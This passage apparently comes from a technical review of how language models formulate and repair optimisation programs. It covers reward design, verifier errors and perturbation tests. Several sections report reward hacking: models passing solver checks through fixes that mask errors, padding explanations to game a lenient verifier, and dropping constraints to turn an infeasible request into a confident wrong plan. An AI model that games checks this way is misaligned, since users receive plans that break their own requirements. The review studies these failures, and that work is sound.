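Ao and colleagues combine status and diagnosis in the reward for the models they trained on planted errors:

```
reward     =  0.5 × outcome + 0.3 × diagnosis + 0.2 × efficiency

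outcome    =  100 if the solver returns "optimal", otherwise –50
diagnosis  =  100 × share of the conflicting constraints that the model named
efficiency =  –1 for each step
```

They subtract another 20 points if the model edits a constraint outside the IIS. Without this penalty, they write, models often reached "optimal" through indirect fixes that masked the root cause. They do not report how often this happened, but their account is first-hand evidence that training on the solver's status can favour repairs that pass without fixing the error.

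The table applies the formula to episodes of two steps in the bakery example, where the IIS has three members.

| Episode | Reward |
|---|---|
| Names all three constraints, edits one of them, reaches "optimal" | 79.6 |
| Names only the swapped rule, corrects it, reaches "optimal" | 59.6 |
| Names none, edits one constraint outside the IIS and one inside it, reaches "optimal" | 29.6 |
| Names all three, does not reach "optimal" | 4.6 |
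| Names none, does not reach "optimal" | –25.4 |

A pass with no diagnosis and a needless edit earns 25 points more than a failure with a perfect diagnosis. The penalty for a needless edit would have to exceed 45 points to reverse that order.

The penalty also fails to discourage most wrong repairs. An IIS is infeasible on its own, so the edit that finally produces "optimal" must change at least one of its members. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary edits but not the deletion of the wrong member. The model receives 79.6 if it names all three constraints and wrongly deletes the loaf minimum, but only 59.6 if it names just the swapped rule and corrects it.

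In some cases, a penalty based on the list of conflicting constraints would count the right repair as off-target. This would happen when the planted error is a variable bound that the list leaves out.

The appendix gives a slightly different version of the reward, which tests whether the edited constraint belongs to the IIS *after* the edit. A formulation that has just become feasible has no IIS, so this rule would subtract 20 points for every successful final edit, right or wrong. This may be a mistake, since the main text refers to the current IIS. The appendix also adds a bonus for unused steps instead of subtracting points for each step used. Passing would still earn far more than failing under these rules. The last of two steps would earn about 70 points for a pass with a full diagnosis, 40 for a pass with none and –15 for a failure with none.

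Ao and colleagues list objective preservation among the things they reward, but neither version of the reward formula includes it. They use the objective value only when they score the trained model.

Ao and colleagues also provide a simulator for training without a solver. When the model targets the faulty constraint, the simulator returns "optimal" 90% of the time if the model loosens it and 70% of the time if the model deletes it. It never returns "optimal" for a rewritten constraint, although rewriting is the only correct repair in the bakery example. A model trained only on this simulator would learn to loosen or delete constraints. They do not report how much of their training used the simulator.

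### What the training changed

Before reinforcement learning, Ao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 696 repair episodes from three stronger models. They kept an episode if it reached "optimal" within five steps and named at least half of the conflict. They prompted the stronger models to make the smallest possible relaxation, to prefer loosening a constraint to deleting it, and to preserve the meaning of the problem. The filter did not check whether the repairs preserved that meaning.

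With imitation alone, the model repaired 419 of 450 linear programs (93.1%) within five steps. Reinforcement learning raised this to 429 (95.3%), and diagnostic accuracy rose from 60.8% to 62.4%. Most of the skill therefore came from imitation, and these experiments provide little evidence about what long training on the reward would do.

After reinforcement learning, the model repaired 45 of the 50 test cases in which only one of several repairs preserves the original objective value, down from 48 before. A reward without an objective-value term could cause such a drop, but a difference of three cases is too small to establish this, and a variant trained with a related method repaired all 50.

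The average IIS has 4.3 members and the right repair may involve only one, so the gap between 95.3% and 62.4% does not mean that a third of the repairs were wrong. In a published example, the trained model names one constraint out of three, and Ao and colleagues mark the diagnosis as correct, although their formula would give it 33%. Neither the 95.3% nor the 62.4% measures whether the repaired formulation is correct.

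A test of different reward weights shows how closely behaviour follows the reward. When Ao and colleagues raised the weight on diagnosis from 20% to 60%, diagnostic accuracy rose from 54.2% to 65.3%, while the repair rate stayed between 93.2% and 95.3%. The improvement in diagnosis would therefore have been hard to detect from the repair rate alone. The results table lists the headline scores under a weight of 40%, but the final formula uses 30%, so the exact effect of each weight is uncertain.

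### SIRL and rewards for the right value

Training a model to write correct formulations, rather than to repair planted errors, usually relies on reference values. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write a formulation and its code in one attempt. Their method, SIRL, adds up rewards for following the required format, writing code that executes and getting the right objective value. In a second stage, the model also gets a bonus for using advanced modelling techniques, but only if its answer is right.

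The trained model averaged 62.1% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for the untrained model. This is strong evidence that a solver-based reward can improve formulations as well as code, at least as measured by objective-value match.

The execution reward is still higher for a program that runs and returns a wrong value than for one that crashes. After training, most programs ran, but many returned the wrong value. On IndustryOR, 96 of 100 programs returned a valid result and 33 had the right value. On OptMATH, a harder benchmark, 170 of 193 returned a valid result and 56 had the right value. Chen and colleagues do not report how many programs ran before training, so marginal correctness cannot be calculated for the training as a whole.

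Such training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. SIRL applies it to the formulation and code but not to the reasoning before them. Chen and colleagues compared this with a version that had no penalty. Without the penalty, 140 OptMATH programs returned a result and 53 were correct. With the partial penalty, 30 more returned a result but only three more were correct. They explain that the version without the penalty tended to add irrelevant constraints from the background of the problem.

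SIRL can also reward a dropped constraint if the reference value is wrong. To produce the reference values, a language model answers each problem in ten roles, such as a Python engineer or an operations research scientist. If a formulation is infeasible, the language model rewrites it. The answer with the highest score then supplies the reference:

```
score  =  √(number of answers with the same objective value)
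        + √(number with the same direction, maximise or minimise)
        + √(number with as many yes/no variables)
        + √(number with as many other whole-number variables)
```

The score does not depend on the constraints themselves. Suppose six of the ten answers to the bakery problem leave out the cake rule and give 235, while four are correct and give 225. The last three terms are the same for all ten, so 235 scores higher (√6 against √4) and becomes the reference. SIRL would then reward models for leaving out the rule and withhold the accuracy reward from correct formulations. If several roles make the same bad repair, it can enter the training data in the same way.

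The size of this problem depends on the model that writes the answers. When Chen and colleagues tested the voting method with Qwen2.5-32B, voting over ten answers gave the right value for 39.3% of MAMO-ComplexLP problems and 36.0% of IndustryOR problems. A stronger model should produce better references. However, they also discarded training problems when a baseline model matched the reference value in at least eight of ten attempts. This removes easy problems, which are also the ones whose reference values have the most support.

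### PEARL and training inside the loop

*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to run its own repair loop. The model has up to eight turns to execute code, read the solver's output and revise, and it learns when to stop. A complete attempt earns 0.1 for using the execution tool's format, 0.2 for final code in the required form, and another 1.0 if the objective value is within 0.001 of the reference. The solver's status does not affect the reward, so a program that returns a wrong value earns no more than one that reports infeasibility in the same format.

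Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 22.2% with a direct prompt, 36.3% with the tools and turn limit but no extra training, and 69.7% after training with a value reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from training rather than from access to the solver.

PEARL's scorer does not check whether the solver proved the answer optimal, so a program that stops early can earn the reward if it reports the right number. More importantly, a formulation can produce the right objective value even when its constraints are wrong. Lu and colleagues call objective agreement "a practical proxy, not a certificate of semantic correctness".

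After training, wrong objective values and solver problems made up a larger share of the remaining failures, and coding and format errors made up a smaller share. This suggests that training fixed coding errors more readily than formulation errors. It does not show that silent failures became more common, because there were fewer failures overall.

Training can also tie a model to one environment, as it did with SIRL. The model had learned to write code for Gurobi's own interface, where it scored 66.8%. When Lu and colleagues had it write for Pyomo, a different modelling package, it scored 36.8%. It did worse because the code was unfamiliar rather than because it understood the problems less well.

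### When wrong answers that pass become more common

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a fixed check accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The status check roughly does this for problems that have a solution. The theory divides answers into correct passes, wrong passes and failures. Let q be the share of passes that are wrong.

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. Let g, h and n be the directions that raise the log-probabilities of correct passes, wrong passes and failures most steeply. Then q increases exactly when:

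```
(h – g) · (g – n)  +  q × |h – g|²  >  0
```

The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same. Wrong passes contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct answers to failures also pushes the model towards wrong passes. For example, a model that learns to write shorter, cleaner code may produce fewer errors but also omit more constraints. The first term can also be negative, in which case it works against the growth of q.

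In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each kind of answer. The first term is then –1 and |h – g|² is 2, so the condition becomes q > ½, and whichever kind of pass is already more common comes to dominate.

This rule gives opposite predictions for two results from ReLoop. After the repair step, 174 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 185 passing programs on RetailOpt-190 were wrong, so q was 94%, and training on status alone would increase it. On MAMO-ComplexLP, 46 of Claude Opus 4.6's 199 passing programs were wrong, so q was 23%, and the same training would reduce it. Real models share weights between all their answers, so these predictions are only illustrative.

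Moya and colleagues show that when q rises, correctness falls only if the shift towards wrong passes outweighs the gain from passing more often. In the three-number case, training a model that is correct 5% of the time and passes wrongly 25% of the time would at first produce more correct answers, but wrong passes would grow faster. If the model already passed wrongly 75% of the time, further training would make it correct less often. Rising accuracy early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a flawed reward is safe.

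Training records alone can't show whether the formulations a check accepts are correct. If the check accepts the same formulations whether all of them are correct or some omit a constraint, the rewards and records are identical in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only those records can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also risking the loss of correct ones. Someone therefore has to audit some of the accepted answers by other means. In their experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

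### A verifier that could not see padding

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) measured a similar effect on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request. A language model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, they could calculate which features mattered. Their measure of faithfulness falls when an explanation omits relevant features or cites irrelevant ones.

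They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on several flawed rewards and, for comparison, on the exact reward. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision.

| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | True faithfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact faithfulness | 0.871 | 0.731 → 0.871 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.731 → 0.667 |
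| Decision is right | 1.000 | 0.731 → 0.714 |

With the sufficiency reward, the model learned to cite almost every feature. One explanation listed eight features when three determined the decision. Adding features could raise the score but never lower it, so the score approached its maximum while the explanations got worse.

With the reward for the right decision, the model passed almost every time from the start. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in each group earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing. The small fall in faithfulness is within the margin of error. A status reward could also leave a model with little to learn from if its programs nearly always run.

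The damage from the sufficiency reward appeared in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied. The task is also very different from optimisation, so the figures do not apply there. The result is still relevant because both checks miss errors in one direction. The sufficiency reward cannot detect irrelevant features, just as a feasibility check cannot detect missing constraints.

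The experiment bears more directly on the diagnosis term in ORLoopBench, which counts how many of the conflicting constraints a model names but does not penalise it for naming others. A model could earn full credit by listing every constraint in the program. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a reward with the same flaw, and the model again padded its answers, scoring 0.974 on the reward but only 0.692 on true faithfulness. The models that Ao and colleagues trained evidently did not list every constraint, since their diagnostic accuracy stayed near 62%.

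### Do models learn to drop constraints?

No study appears to have directly measured whether reinforcement learning teaches models to drop constraints. The nearest evidence comes from *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for matching a reference outcome, which can be a value or a status such as "infeasible". Two mathematics graduate students then examined the answers the model gave to 516 problems before and after training. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

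| Assessment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 266 | 327 |
| Variable error | 34 | 4 |
| Coding error | 56 | 37 |
| Constraint error | 93 | 83 |
| Objective error | 67 | 65 |

Training produced 61 more fully correct answers, but only ten of these came from the fall in constraint errors. Training removed almost nine in ten variable errors and about one in nine constraint errors. As a result, the share of errors that were constraint errors rose from 37% to 44%, although their number fell.

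These figures suggest that training on reference values does not make constraints worse overall. They do not rule out an increase in missing constraints, because the category also includes wrong and invented ones, and a fall in those could hide the increase.

The reviewers also rated the constraints in the code, whose accuracy rose only from 58.3% to 59.7% after training. This rating must use a stricter standard or a different unit, since 63.4% of the trained model's answers counted as fully correct. A model trained to imitate reference programs scored 78.7% on the same rating. Training on complete formulations may therefore improve constraints more than rewarding the final value, although Guan and colleagues found that the imitating model's explanations of its constraints were no better.

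A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one when the solver returns "optimal" and the other when its result matches the reference value. Reviewers would then count the constraints from the problem text that each copy leaves out, before and after training. Guan and colleagues tested only the second kind of reward, so their small improvement cannot show how training on the solver's status alone would affect a model.

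## When the problem as stated has no solution

A solver may report that an optimisation model is infeasible because the language model made a mistake, as with the swapped cake rule in the bakery draft, or because the written requirements conflict, as in the theme park with only 100 vehicles for 300 visitors. In the second case, "infeasible" is the correct answer, and the solver returns it on the first run.

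If no plan meets the written requirements, any formulation that allows a plan must break at least one of them, so every "optimal" status is a silent failure. A loop that treats "infeasible" as an error will therefore either use up its attempts or return a wrong plan. In the a/b model of repeated repair, a is 0 for such a problem, and extra rounds only make a wrong pass more likely.

The rule "infeasible means try again" also gets worse as language models improve. Let k be the share of requests that have no solution, and e the share of solvable requests for which the draft is infeasible by mistake. If every draft of an impossible request is infeasible, then:

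```
share of infeasible verdicts that are correct  =  k / (k + (1 – k) × e)
```

Suppose 5% of requests are impossible. If a weak model wrongly formulates 20% of the solvable requests as infeasible, about 21% of the infeasible verdicts are correct. If a better model does this for only 2% of them, 72% of the verdicts are correct, so most retries are attempts to repair a correct formulation.

### ORPilot's retry loop

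Xie built ORPilot for business users, whose requests are more likely than textbook problems to contain conflicting requirements. The paper reports that one or two rounds of ORPilot's repair loop resolve most failures, but not how many of the resulting formulations are correct.

Xie acknowledges that the loop does not distinguish between the two causes of infeasibility. Xie argues that retrying helps if the draft contains a wrong bound or a misspecified constraint, but is "counterproductive when infeasibility is inherent to the problem as specified". In that case, Xie expects the loop to waste time and money before reporting a failure.

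That is the better of the two endings, but it assumes that no revision can produce a feasible plan. This is true only of revisions that respect the problem as stated, and a language model can always drop the fleet limit. Xie notes that ORPilot has no way to detect a silent failure, so an impossible request could end in a confident report of a plan that breaks the user's own rules.

Xie proposes two additions. The first is a small classifier that would decide, before any retry, whether the draft or the request is at fault. It would use the solver's status code, the structure of the constraints and features that a language model extracts from the text. The second would explain the confirmed conflicts in plain language, for example that weekly production capacity conflicts with the minimum demand in week 3. Xie has built neither, so there are no results on how well they would work.

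ORPilot's tests could not have revealed the problem either. For the largest, which has 361,092 demand figures, Xie set the factories' capacities after the demand, at roughly 1.5 times what they might have to serve, so that a solution would exist. Another assigns freight to carriers but allows any shipment to stay unassigned, so a plan always exists. Xie skipped the infeasible and unbounded problems in the NL4OPT benchmark. A classifier would need training examples of problems without a solution, which these tests leave out.

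Before any modelling starts, ORPilot interviews the user one question at a time and presents a summary for the user to confirm. This may reveal two rules that contradict each other. It is less likely to reveal a conflict in the numbers, such as a customer's December order that exceeds what the nearest depots can handle, because the user supplies the numbers later in separate files.

### Does ReLoop force plans out of impossible problems?

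Lian and colleagues describe one of the eight groups in ReLoop's retail benchmark as having "deliberately tight or infeasible configurations". Their system treats every infeasible verdict as fatal and regenerates the code. With Claude Opus 4.6, all 190 programs ended with a feasible plan. If some of the problems had no solution, the system must have turned correct verdicts into wrong plans, which would be direct evidence of the danger.

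The benchmark doesn't support that conclusion, because none of its 190 problems can be infeasible. The retailer may always lose sales and pay a penalty, so ordering nothing and losing every sale satisfies all the constraints in the reference formulation, including the limits on storage, labour, budget and waste.

A plan that loses every sale is very expensive but still feasible. The published demand and penalties imply that losing every sale in the base case would cost about 1.43 million, whereas the optimal cost in three slightly altered versions of that case is between 370,000 and 392,000.

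The public description of the dataset, *RetailOpt 190* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), does not make clear whether any problem has "infeasible" as its reference status. The description allows that status, and the dataset's status column contains two different values. The second value is probably a time limit, because two of the scenarios with whole-number orders reach the solver's 60-second limit and an infeasible reference would contradict the published formulation.

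Regenerating infeasible drafts was therefore the right policy for this benchmark. The models' zero scores on the group with extreme demand or storage are weak evidence about the effect of pressure to restore feasibility, since all five scored zero on the group about scarce storage and supply too.

ReLoop has not been tested on requests whose requirements really conflict. Its published algorithm can return either a program with a feasible plan or the status "failed". With "failed" it returns the last code and an empty list of diagnostics, although it has already computed the IIS to give to the language model. Passing the IIS on to the user as well would be a small change, and would show them which constraints conflict.

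### How the weights decide who loses

If the requirements really conflict, someone has to decide which to relax, because an IIS identifies a set of conflicting constraints without ranking them.

Elastic programming turns this choice into another optimisation problem. It gives each constraint that may give way a slack variable, as in the penalised version of the bakery's cake rule, and looks for the cheapest set of violations. If S is the set of constraints that may give way, the problem is:

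```
minimise     Σ wᵢsᵢ                              over i in S
subject to   aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ + sᵢ         for i in S
             aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ              for all other i
             sᵢ ≥ 0
```

The weight wᵢ is the penalty for violating constraint i by one unit. Because the original objective is left out, the solution gives the smallest weighted change, which may not produce the best plan. To find the best plan under the new limits, the user accepts the change and solves the original problem with them.

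For the theme park, let s₁ be the number of rickshaws above the 40% limit, s₂ the number of visitors left behind and s₃ the number of extra vehicles. The sum that proved the conflict, with multipliers of 1, 1 and 2.4, now gives:

```
s₁ + s₂ + 2.4s₃  ≥  60
```

The park can therefore exceed the rickshaw limit by 60, leave 60 visitors behind, add 25 vehicles, or combine these options. The weights determine which choice has the lowest total penalty.

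| Price of a rickshaw above the limit | Price of a visitor left behind | Price of an extra vehicle | Cheapest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 extra vehicles |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 60 visitors left behind |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 60 rickshaws above the limit |

Equal weights favour some violations over others, depending on the units. If the formulation counts visitors in hundreds, leaving 60 behind is a violation of 0.6, and with all weights at 1 this becomes the change with the smallest penalty. When a language model adds slacks with a weight of 1, or some large round number, those weights set the park's priorities, probably without anyone noticing.

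A weighted sum also tends to put the whole burden on one party. In the ORLoopBench example where suppliers can deliver 100 units and customers want 115, the customer with the lowest weight loses supply first. If all the weights are equal, every way of sharing the missing 15 units gives the same weighted sum, so the solver's choice is arbitrary. A company that wants to share the shortage can minimise the largest percentage cut instead. Each customer then loses about 13%, if every supplier can reach every customer.

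Sometimes the problem text already gives the penalty weights. The retail problems in ReLoop's benchmark state a penalty of 50, 80 or 40 for each lost sale, depending on the product. The lost-sales variable in the reference formulation is a slack, but it is legitimate because the user set its penalty, unlike a slack that a language model adds to escape an infeasible verdict.

### Asking the user which requirement can change

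OptiChat, a chatbot from Purdue University, leaves the choice of S to the user. In the first version, from 2023, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the IIS in everyday language and suggest numbers that could change at low cost. One example in their prompts was that a company can enlarge a storage tank but cannot add hours to the day. The user then confirms which numbers may change, and the solver computes the smallest total adjustment to those numbers alone that resolves the conflict. If no such adjustment exists, this problem is infeasible too, and the user has to make another choice.

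OptiChat discourages users from changing numbers that multiply a variable, such as the three seats in a rickshaw. These numbers often describe physical facts, and making one adjustable would multiply one unknown by another, making the model much harder to solve. OptiChat warns users who insist but doesn't forbid the change.

Chen and colleagues tested this version with eight people who had never troubleshot optimisation models and seven who had. The beginners reported successfully repairing 88% of their assigned models, and the experienced users 96.77%. These are good results for a first system, especially among the beginners, but the paper gives no success rate without OptiChat. It also doesn't define success, so a repair may have restored feasibility through a change that no real company would accept. Experienced users most often gave a neutral answer when asked whether the chatbot's misunderstandings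 were easy to correct.

Experienced users in the study needed 15 to 30 minutes to read and understand the model in 76.3% of cases. Once they had found the cause, 52.6% of the repairs took less than five minutes. Explaining the conflict may therefore save more time than repairing it automatically.

*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to other kinds of question and tested it on 24 optimisation models. A typical question about infeasibility is how much the maximum production capacities must rise, and the answer is a minimum, such as 50 units at the first facility. With either GPT-4.1 or o3, the system handled 89.7% of these questions correctly, meaning it called the right function with the right inputs. When the language models had to write the code themselves instead of using ready-made functions, the scores fell to 0% and 33.3% respectively. Newer language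 models would probably do better, but a developer has little reason to have any of them rewrite a standard calculation each time.

The system in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* computes several plans with different balances between travel cost and broken rules, rather than fixing the weights in advance. A language model then turns the plans into suggestions. For the theme park, one suggestion might be to add 25 vehicles, and another to add 10 and leave 36 visitors behind. A manager can compare these options more easily than weights.

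Both versions of OptiChat start from code that an expert wrote, which limits what they can show about repair loops. A language model's draft may contain a rule that the user never stated. Suppose a system working from such a draft asks the bakery's owner whether the bakery could add 50 oven hours or bake fewer loaves. The owner might agree to one of these, although the only fault is the swapped cake rule. If the question also states that rule in words, "at least two cakes for every loaf", the owner will probably object. The system should therefore show the user every conflicting rule before asking which one can change.

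### When to repair and when to stop

An IIS can help distinguish the two causes without a check of the whole formulation. Its members conflict regardless of what else is in the code, so if the text requires all of them, the request has no solution, even if the draft has mistakes elsewhere. An IIS is often small, so there may be only a handful of constraints to compare with the text.

The comparison must also cover variable bounds and whole-number requirements, and the variables must mean the same thing in every member. It must include any sentence that permits an exception. For example, a constraint requiring the retailer to meet all demand may seem to match the demand figures, even though another sentence in the problem statement allows lost sales.

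Other evidence is useful when the comparison leaves doubt.

| Evidence | Likely cause | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A conflicting constraint has no source in the text, or reverses its source | Modelling mistake | A real conflict may remain after the correction |
| The text sets a price for falling short | Modelling mistake, probably a missing slack | The price may apply to only one of the requirements |
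| The company's current plan obeys all the written rules, but the draft forbids it | Modelling mistake | The demand or capacity may have changed since |
| Totals taken directly from the text conflict, such as a supply of 100 and a demand of 115 | Real conflict | The text may contain a typing error |
| Several independent drafts have the same conflict | Real conflict | The drafts may share a misreading |

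The last kind of evidence is the weakest, because many models share some mistakes, such as the reversed product substitution in ReLoop's pilot tests.

These considerations lead to a different rule for infeasible verdicts:

```
compute an IIS
match each member to the sentence or data entry behind it
if a member has no source or misstates it:
    correct that member to fit the text, and run again
else if a match is unclear:
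    ask the user what the sentence means
else:
    stop, report the conflict, and ask which requirement can change
```

Under this rule, the loop continues only while it finds a specific mismatch between the code and the text. An incorrect match can still make the loop continue or stop when it shouldn't, particularly if the model that misread the sentence also does the matching. Showing users each constraint beside its source gives them a chance to notice the error.

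The final report should give the size of each possible change but no plan. The theme park's manager would learn that 100 vehicles can carry at most 240 visitors under the 40% rule, and that moving 300 would take either 25 more vehicles or 60 more rickshaws than the rule allows. The manager's answer then becomes part of the written problem, and the next draft has to match the amended text.

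## Finding missing constraints by changing the data

Comparing an IIS with the text cannot expose a missing constraint. If the language model deletes the bakery's cake rule, the solver returns "optimal", so there is no IIS to examine.

A perturbation test can find such an error by changing a number in the problem, solving again and comparing the two answers. If the bakery's oven hours fell from 100 to almost none, a program that contains the oven limit would have to return a very different plan or no plan. If it returned the same plan, it would evidently not be using the number. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as checking relations between several runs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. The test therefore suits a company that doesn't know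 its optimal plan in advance.

### ReLoop's perturbation tests

Lian and colleagues' ReLoop runs its perturbation tests once a program has returned a feasible plan. The language model rereads the problem text and lists up to ten required constraints, with the type of each and the number that governs it. It then makes a similar list of up to ten cost and revenue terms. ReLoop changes the numbers one at a time and runs the solver after each change.

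| Number | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.001 |
| Demand | 100 |
| Number in any other constraint | 0.01 |
| Cost | 0.001 |
| Revenue | 100 |
| Number in any other objective term | 0.01 |

The result depends on how far the optimal value moves:

```
change  =  |new value – old value| / |old value|

below 5%                 warning: probably missing, send for repair
5% to 30%                uncertain: record it, but do not repair
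30% or more              pass
infeasible               pass (for constraints)
```

In the bakery, the cake rule limits cakes to 0.5 times the number of loaves. ReLoop would change this number to 0.005, because it is neither a capacity nor a demand. The correct formulation then allows almost no cakes, and the profit falls from 225 to about 200.5, a change of 10.9%. ReLoop treats this result as uncertain and leaves the formulation alone. If the code is missing the cake rule, the profit is 235 before and after the change, so ReLoop correctly gives a warning and prompts the language model for a repair.

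This good result depends on details of the example. If the language model listed the cake rule as a demand, ReLoop would multiply 0.5 by 100. The rule would then no longer restrict anything, and the profit would rise by only 4.4%, to 235. The correct formulation would therefore get a warning, which is a false alarm. It would also get one if a cake earned 2 instead of 5, because the best plan would then have no cakes and tightening the cake rule would change nothing.

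A pass shows that the number affects the result, but the code may still use it incorrectly. Suppose the bakery had 150 oven hours and the code still contained the swapped rule, which requires at least two cakes per loaf. The solver would return 30 loaves and 60 cakes. ReLoop's change would raise the requirement to 200 cakes per loaf and make the formulation infeasible. ReLoop would count the infeasibility as proof that the rule is present.

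ReLoop also has to find each number in the program, which is easy if the code looks up its data in a table. If the language model wrote the numbers directly into the code, ReLoop searches for a variable with a similar name and changes its value.

### How many formulations the tests corrected

On MAMO-ComplexLP, the tests and the repairs they triggered corrected 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's formulations and broke two, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they corrected four and broke none, raising accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. The number of programs that ran stayed the same for both models, so the gains came from turning silent failures into correct formulations, whereas ReLoop's execution repair mostly increases the number of programs that run. Among programs that ran, the share that were correct rose from 76.9% to 81.4% for Claude and from 68.3% to 70.6% for DeepSeek.

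The tests can give false alarms, so it is reassuring that only two of Claude's 153 correct formulations became wrong. However, the tests were not the only safeguard, since ReLoop also undoes repairs that move the objective value too far. Lian and colleagues do not report how many correct formulations received a warning.

The tests did not improve strict accuracy on RetailOpt-190 for either model. Lian and colleagues explain that the errors there are mostly structural, meaning that the language model breaks the problem down wrongly but consistently, and the resulting program responds plausibly to every change in the data. The reversed product substitution could behave this way, because the program still uses all the numbers but lets the wrong product replace the other. On MAMO-ComplexLP, the errors are more often a single missing constraint or cost term, which is the kind of error the tests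 are meant to detect.

Of the objective values that Lian and colleagues compared with the reference values on IndustryOR, 34% were less than 1% away and 47% were more than 10% away. They attribute the small differences to slightly wrong coefficients, which the tests cannot detect, and the large ones to misunderstandings too deep to repair in three attempts.

### Why a constraint can be present without affecting the answer

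Lian and colleagues state the principle behind their tests only for active constraints (those that restrict the best plan) and for cost terms that are not negligible. But ReLoop tests every constraint on the language model's list, active or not. If the result doesn't change, the constraint may be missing, or it may be present but inactive for this particular plan.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how often this causes false alarms. They applied their own version of ReLoop's tests, with the same 5% threshold, to 326 human-written formulations of short textbook-style problems from the NL4OPT benchmark. The tests flagged 54.9% of these correct formulations. Li and Hai gave their version the exact position of every number in each formulation, so the false alarms did not come from changing the wrong number.

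They also prove that no other threshold would solve the problem. In the theme park example, the park needs 125 vehicles to carry 300 visitors with as few scooters as possible. If it owned 200,000 vehicles, dividing that number by 1,000 would still leave 200, so the plan would stay the same and any threshold above zero would produce a false alarm. A threshold of exactly zero would never produce a warning, because no change can be smaller than zero.

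The theme park's fleet is unrealistically large, but the same thing happens whenever a company runs out of one resource while it still has plenty of another. Formulations with and without the unneeded limit return the same answers before and after the change. A test that compares only those answers must either flag both formulations, raising a false alarm, or accept both, missing the error. This probably also explains why Lian and colleagues found that moving the lower threshold between 1% and 10% changed accuracy by less than one point. A constraint that has no effect produces a change of zero, which is below all those thresholds.

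In the ORSMT study, Zhang and colleagues tried ReLoop's perturbation tests on programs by six sizes of Qwen2.5. The tests returned a decision on only 803 of 18,204 outputs. These included 375 programs that provably differed from the formulation the language model had written down, and the tests flagged 324 of them (86%). But the tests also flagged 369 programs that matched their written formulation. At most 428 matching programs can have received a decision, so the tests flagged at least 86% of those too.

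On these outputs, a warning was therefore almost no help in telling whether the code matched the written formulation. Some of the 369 warnings may still have been right, because the code and the written formulation can both leave out the same requirement stated in the text. The 803 outputs may be unrepresentative, since they are only 4% of the total.

### Tests that a correct formulation cannot fail

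Li and Hai replace the threshold with rules that follow from optimisation theory. They first give each number in the text one of six roles. In the bakery, the 100 oven hours are a capacity and the 30 loaves are a requirement. The hours per loaf and per cake are rates, and the profits of 2 and 5 are rewards. The other two roles are cost and ratio. Li and Hai define a ratio as a share of a total, so the rule that there may be at most half as many cakes as loaves would become a rule that cakes may make up at most a third of all items.

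A formulation is faithful to these roles if it maximises or minimises as stated in the text and uses each number only where its role allows. A capacity, for example, may appear only as the upper limit of one constraint. A test is sound for a class of formulations if every formulation in that class passes it. If a test is sound for faithful formulations, any formulation that fails it is not faithful, but one that passes may still be unfaithful.

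The battery, as Li and Hai call their collection of tests, has six classes that check a formulation's structure.

| Class | Change to the data | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise or lower one number | More oven hours cannot reduce the bakery's profit, and a higher loaf minimum cannot increase it |
| Curvature | Try three evenly spaced values of a limit | The profit with 100 oven hours is at least the average of the profits with 90 and 110 |
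| Crush | Set a capacity to zero or a requirement very high | The formulation becomes infeasible, if the declared formulation does |
| Prohibitive limit | Make one product far too expensive or slow to make | If a cake takes a million oven hours, the profit is 200, as in a bakery that sells no cakes |
| Annihilation | Set every requirement to zero in a problem that only minimises costs | The cost is zero: a theme park with no visitors needs no scooters |
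| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable products | The optimal value stays the same |

Of the two remaining checks, one compares the direction of optimisation with the text, and the other looks for faulty calculations, for instance by testing whether tripling the objective triples the optimal value. Any mixed-integer linear program passes the second check, even if it models the wrong problem, so a failure points to a fault in the code around the formulation.

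The main theorem is that a faithful formulation passes every test whose preconditions hold. The proof for the direction tests uses the fact that loosening a constraint never removes a plan, so the best plan cannot get worse, even with whole-number variables. The curvature test relies on diminishing returns, which hold for linear programs but not always for whole-number ones, so Li and Hai drop the whole-number requirements before running it. In the prohibitive-limit test, the best plan stops using the product beyond a finite point, and making the product even slower or more expensive has no further effect.

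A formulation can be correct without being "faithful", and it may then fail the direction test. Suppose the bakery pays rent of 3 for every available oven hour, used or not. The number 100 then belongs in both the oven limit and the objective, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. An extra hour earns only 2.25, which is less than its rent, so raising the number lowers the profit and a correct formulation fails the test.

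The prohibitive-limit test has its own exception, because it must use a specific number to represent a prohibitive cost. Li and Hai constructed correct formulations with cost ratios so extreme that the test rejected them at trial costs of a million and a billion. The formulations passed when the trial costs were larger.

### Testing the bakery for two missing rules

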